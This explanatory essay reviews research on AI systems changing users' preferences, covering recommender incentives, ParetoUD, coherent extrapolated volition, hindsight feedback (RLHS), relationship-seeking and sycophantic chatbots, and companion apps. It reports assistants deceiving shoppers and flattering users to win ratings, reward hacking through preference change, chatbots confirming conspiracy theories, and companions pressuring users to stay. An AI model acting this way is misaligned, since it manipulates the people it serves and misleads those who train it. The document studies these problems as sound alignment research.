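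### What current methods reward

Carroll and colleagues compare these objectives with the ways developers train AI systems. Some recommender systems learn by trial and error to maximise a user's total engagement over time. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so this is close to scoring each day by that day's preferences, and such a system may score higher by changing the user's preferences. In Bob's case, conversion scores 0 over two days, while doing nothing scores 20. Over three days, conversion scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with one possible, irreversible change. If a changed user would yield a higher average reward in the long run than an unchanged one could, changing the user is the best plan for any system that looks far enough ahead.

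Making the system plan only for the short term can remove its incentive to change users' preferences, but it may create other incentives. Clickbait gets a click immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system has a stronger incentive to show it. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

The problem arises for chatbots trained by reward modelling. Developers collect people's judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to score well with that model. If developers learn a user's preferences once and then train the chatbot to satisfy them over long conversations, it serves her initial preferences and may lock them in. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers after reading them, which Carroll and colleagues think is closer to using final preferences. An answer can then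 win by flattering its reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This analysis rests on simplifying assumptions about training, and it identifies what training would reward, not how often deployed systems change people.

### Does any objective avoid both dangers?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Besides the four in Bob's table, they consider planning only one step ahead, forbidding any policy that alters how the person's preferences would have evolved, and judging everything by one privileged set of preferences. Their main proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, it selects one whose score under any of these reward functions can't be raised without lowering its score under another.

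ParetoUD protects Bob, because his ordinary self would object to any day of conspiracy theories. But Diana's tired self would object to any nudge, so her trainer could never act. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives risk either undesirable influence or excessive caution, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

They haven't proved that a ninth objective must fail, but their case is persuasive because the difficulty remains even when they assume that the system knows exactly what the person's preferences are and how those preferences will change. They also add up scores from different cognitive states, which assumes a common scale, as Pettigrew's weighted rule does. They take some comfort in knowing that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

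Later work has tried to limit a system's influence on preferences instead of avoiding it. *Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction, and proposes that a system should promote people's well-being within several constraints. One is a form of the endorsement test, under which the person's final self must not be too dissatisfied with what happened. Another limits how far her preferences can diverge from those she would have had under some baseline, both in total and in a single step. A third forbids the system from adding to the factual errors that shape her preferences. The others require it to avoid increasing the conflict between her short-term wants and deeper values, and to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

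The endorsement constraint wouldn't protect Bob, because his converted self is content. The other limits would have to protect him, and the one on factual errors probably could if the theories were false. Diana might do better than under ParetoUD, since the baseline could be a human trainer instead of no trainer. But *Constructive Alignment* doesn't settle which baseline to use or how much influence is too much. It acknowledges that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person is already heading towards addiction or violence.

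Systems must also deal with changes they didn't cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral judgments changed over time in different ways, some of which may have been authentic changes of mind. It recommends following a later judgment if it reflects fuller deliberation, and sometimes ignoring a change that doesn't. To tell these cases apart, a system needs to know why a person's judgment changed, which the person's answers alone may not reveal.

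*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population. Values can shift between generations or after a sudden change in conditions, and a system trained on older judgments will not reflect the change. A recommender may also learn from choices that its own recommendations produced, which makes its users more alike and the recommendations less useful to them.

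### Coherent extrapolated volition

Designers who want to privilege one set of preferences might choose those of an idealised self, which many philosophers use to define a person's good. Yudkowsky (2004) made an early proposal of this kind for powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, were closer to their own ideals and had developed further together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, look for desires that converged, and base its goals on them.

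*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents this as an alternative to programming a particular ethical theory into a machine. The designers would only need to know how to build a system that could discover what goals people would want on reflection, without knowing the right goals themselves. It would also be harder for such a system to win approval by spreading falsehoods. Converted Bob may want conspiracy theories every day, but he presumably wouldn't if he knew they were false.

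An older version of LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the proposal's two main problems are that nobody knows how to program it and that human values might not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. He thought he had confused a starting procedure for a safe AI with a description of a good world to live in.

On convergence, crazy88 quotes Yudkowsky's clarification that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what people would want. Where reflection could lead to several results, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them itself. This limit is sensible, but like ParetoUD, it lets the AI act only where the possible judges agree, so it could also leave the AI with little to do.

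Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain idealised preferences in practice, because the cognitive states that would produce them may be impossible to reach. They also point out that designers must decide which idealisation is correct, and that serving it could still change the actual person for the worse. If Derek's idealised self had the ambition to be a poet, serving that ambition could likewise change the actual Derek for the worse.

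### Asking for a verdict after the outcome

Hindsight feedback is much less ambitious, and researchers have tested it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people usually rate a chatbot's answer before they find out whether it was good advice, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen. A shopping assistant can raise a customer's expectations, and its own rating, by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

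In Liang and colleagues' method, a second AI model simulates what happens when the customer acts on the advice. She might learn, for example, that the television lacks the resolution she needed. She, or a model standing in for her, rates the assistant only after the simulation. The simulation doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating doesn't raise the assistant's rating. They show that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

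They trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. They used 10,000 training examples for each task, and a larger language model played the users who gave feedback. In the shopping task, they scored the result 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if she bought something that lacked a feature she required. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. If she paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400, the score would be 0.8. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed this score below zero, while training on hindsight ratings raised both.

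The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of an assistant trained in one of the two ways:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate measures how often people chose to return what they had bought. The two assistants seemed almost equally good until people found out what they had actually bought.

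This is a machine form of the endorsement test, since it rewards advice that a person would endorse after seeing the results. It worked well here because the customers' mistakes were about products. Each participant received a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, and the assistant had no chance to talk them out of it. The theory behind the method also treats the user's preferences as fixed.

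Suppose an assistant persuades a thrifty customer that owning the newest screen matters more than saving money. She buys an expensive television, the simulation correctly shows it working as promised, and she gives the assistant the highest rating. Collecting her rating in hindsight removes the reward for deceiving her about the television, but the assistant is still rewarded for changing what she wants from one. Converted Bob would also approve of his conspiracy theories in hindsight, as long as nothing in the simulated outcome changed his mind. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether a system would learn to change people's preferences to get better ratings.

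Designers could close the gap by scoring the outcome by what the customer wanted before the conversation, but this brings back the risk of lock-in. They could instead have it scored by a judge who hadn't spoken to the assistant, but the judge might not share the customer's tastes. Either method may be good enough in a shop. Both are less suitable for a tutor or therapist, whom people often consult because they want to change.

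### Wanting more without being better off

The best evidence that AI can change what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and one topic, either personal matters or politics. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

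At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and this gap widened slightly. They also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. A single conversation had no clear effect on that intention a month later.

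After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on participants' emotional health (which covered depression, anxiety and general well-being) or on their loneliness and social connection. They improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit faded. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

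Participants varied around these averages, and in 23 per cent of them attachment to the AI grew while enjoyment of it declined. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if they also discuss personal matters instead of politics. The effects are modest and the experiment lasted only four weeks, but it shows why a wish to return is poor evidence of benefit. Similarly, many people in the digital addiction experiment chose to limit apps they kept using.

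Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the strongest effects, and participants resisted the most extreme one. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was approaching the level at which attachment peaked.

Flattery has a similar effect on people who want advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants trusted a flattering model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about, which may be partly because the flattering model mentioned the other person less often. A developer who judged these models by user ratings would choose the flattering one, even though it made people less willing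 to repair their conflicts.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for related problems, namely exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among the conversations that users chose to rate, they approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than average.

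Sharma and colleagues found a few dozen conversations in which users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, often because it didn't sound like them. In a similar number, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most users in this second group expressed no regret and kept believing the theories. The endorsement test would detect the first group's mistake but not the second's. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether anyone changed their mind later. They found no evidence that Claude had distorted anyone's value judgments, though a user might not notice such a change or mention it to the chatbot. The false beliefs are a different problem, because an informed adviser could in principle correct them.

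Some companion chatbots pressure users to stay. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that expressed needs and made users feel responsible for meeting them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. These accounts can't show how common such pressure is, but they do show why someone might keep returning to a companion without thinking that it improves their life.

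The evidence on recommender systems is older and mostly concerns behaviour. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. It also cites a study from before the 2018 American election, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised, followed the news less and reported greater well-being. Neither study shows that a recommender changed anyone's fundamental preferences, but the second is further evidence that people can keep using a service that makes them feel worse.

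### Following a role instead of a preference

If approval and continued use are poor guides, designers could aim at something other than satisfying preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences don't adequately represent human values. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

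Human professionals already work this way to some extent. A doctor who leaves a patient dependent on painkillers has failed as a doctor, even if the patient is grateful, and we can see this without deciding which of the patient's selves is the true one. Roles could also explain why Bob's and Diana's cases seem different even though their numbers are the same. Urging tired people to exercise is part of a personal trainer's job, as Diana presumably knew when she signed up, whereas turning people into conspiracy theorists is not part of a recommender's job.

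The proposal is less helpful where a role is new or disputed. People broadly agree about what a trainer may do to change a client, but not about whether an AI companion may say it is lonely or ask a user to stay. Users would have a say in setting that standard, and some of their views would be influenced by an attachment that the companion had produced. The negotiators would have to decide how much weight to give those views. Ignoring them would mean overruling the people who knew the companions best, but if the negotiators deferred to them, a company could win looser standards by making its product harder to leave.
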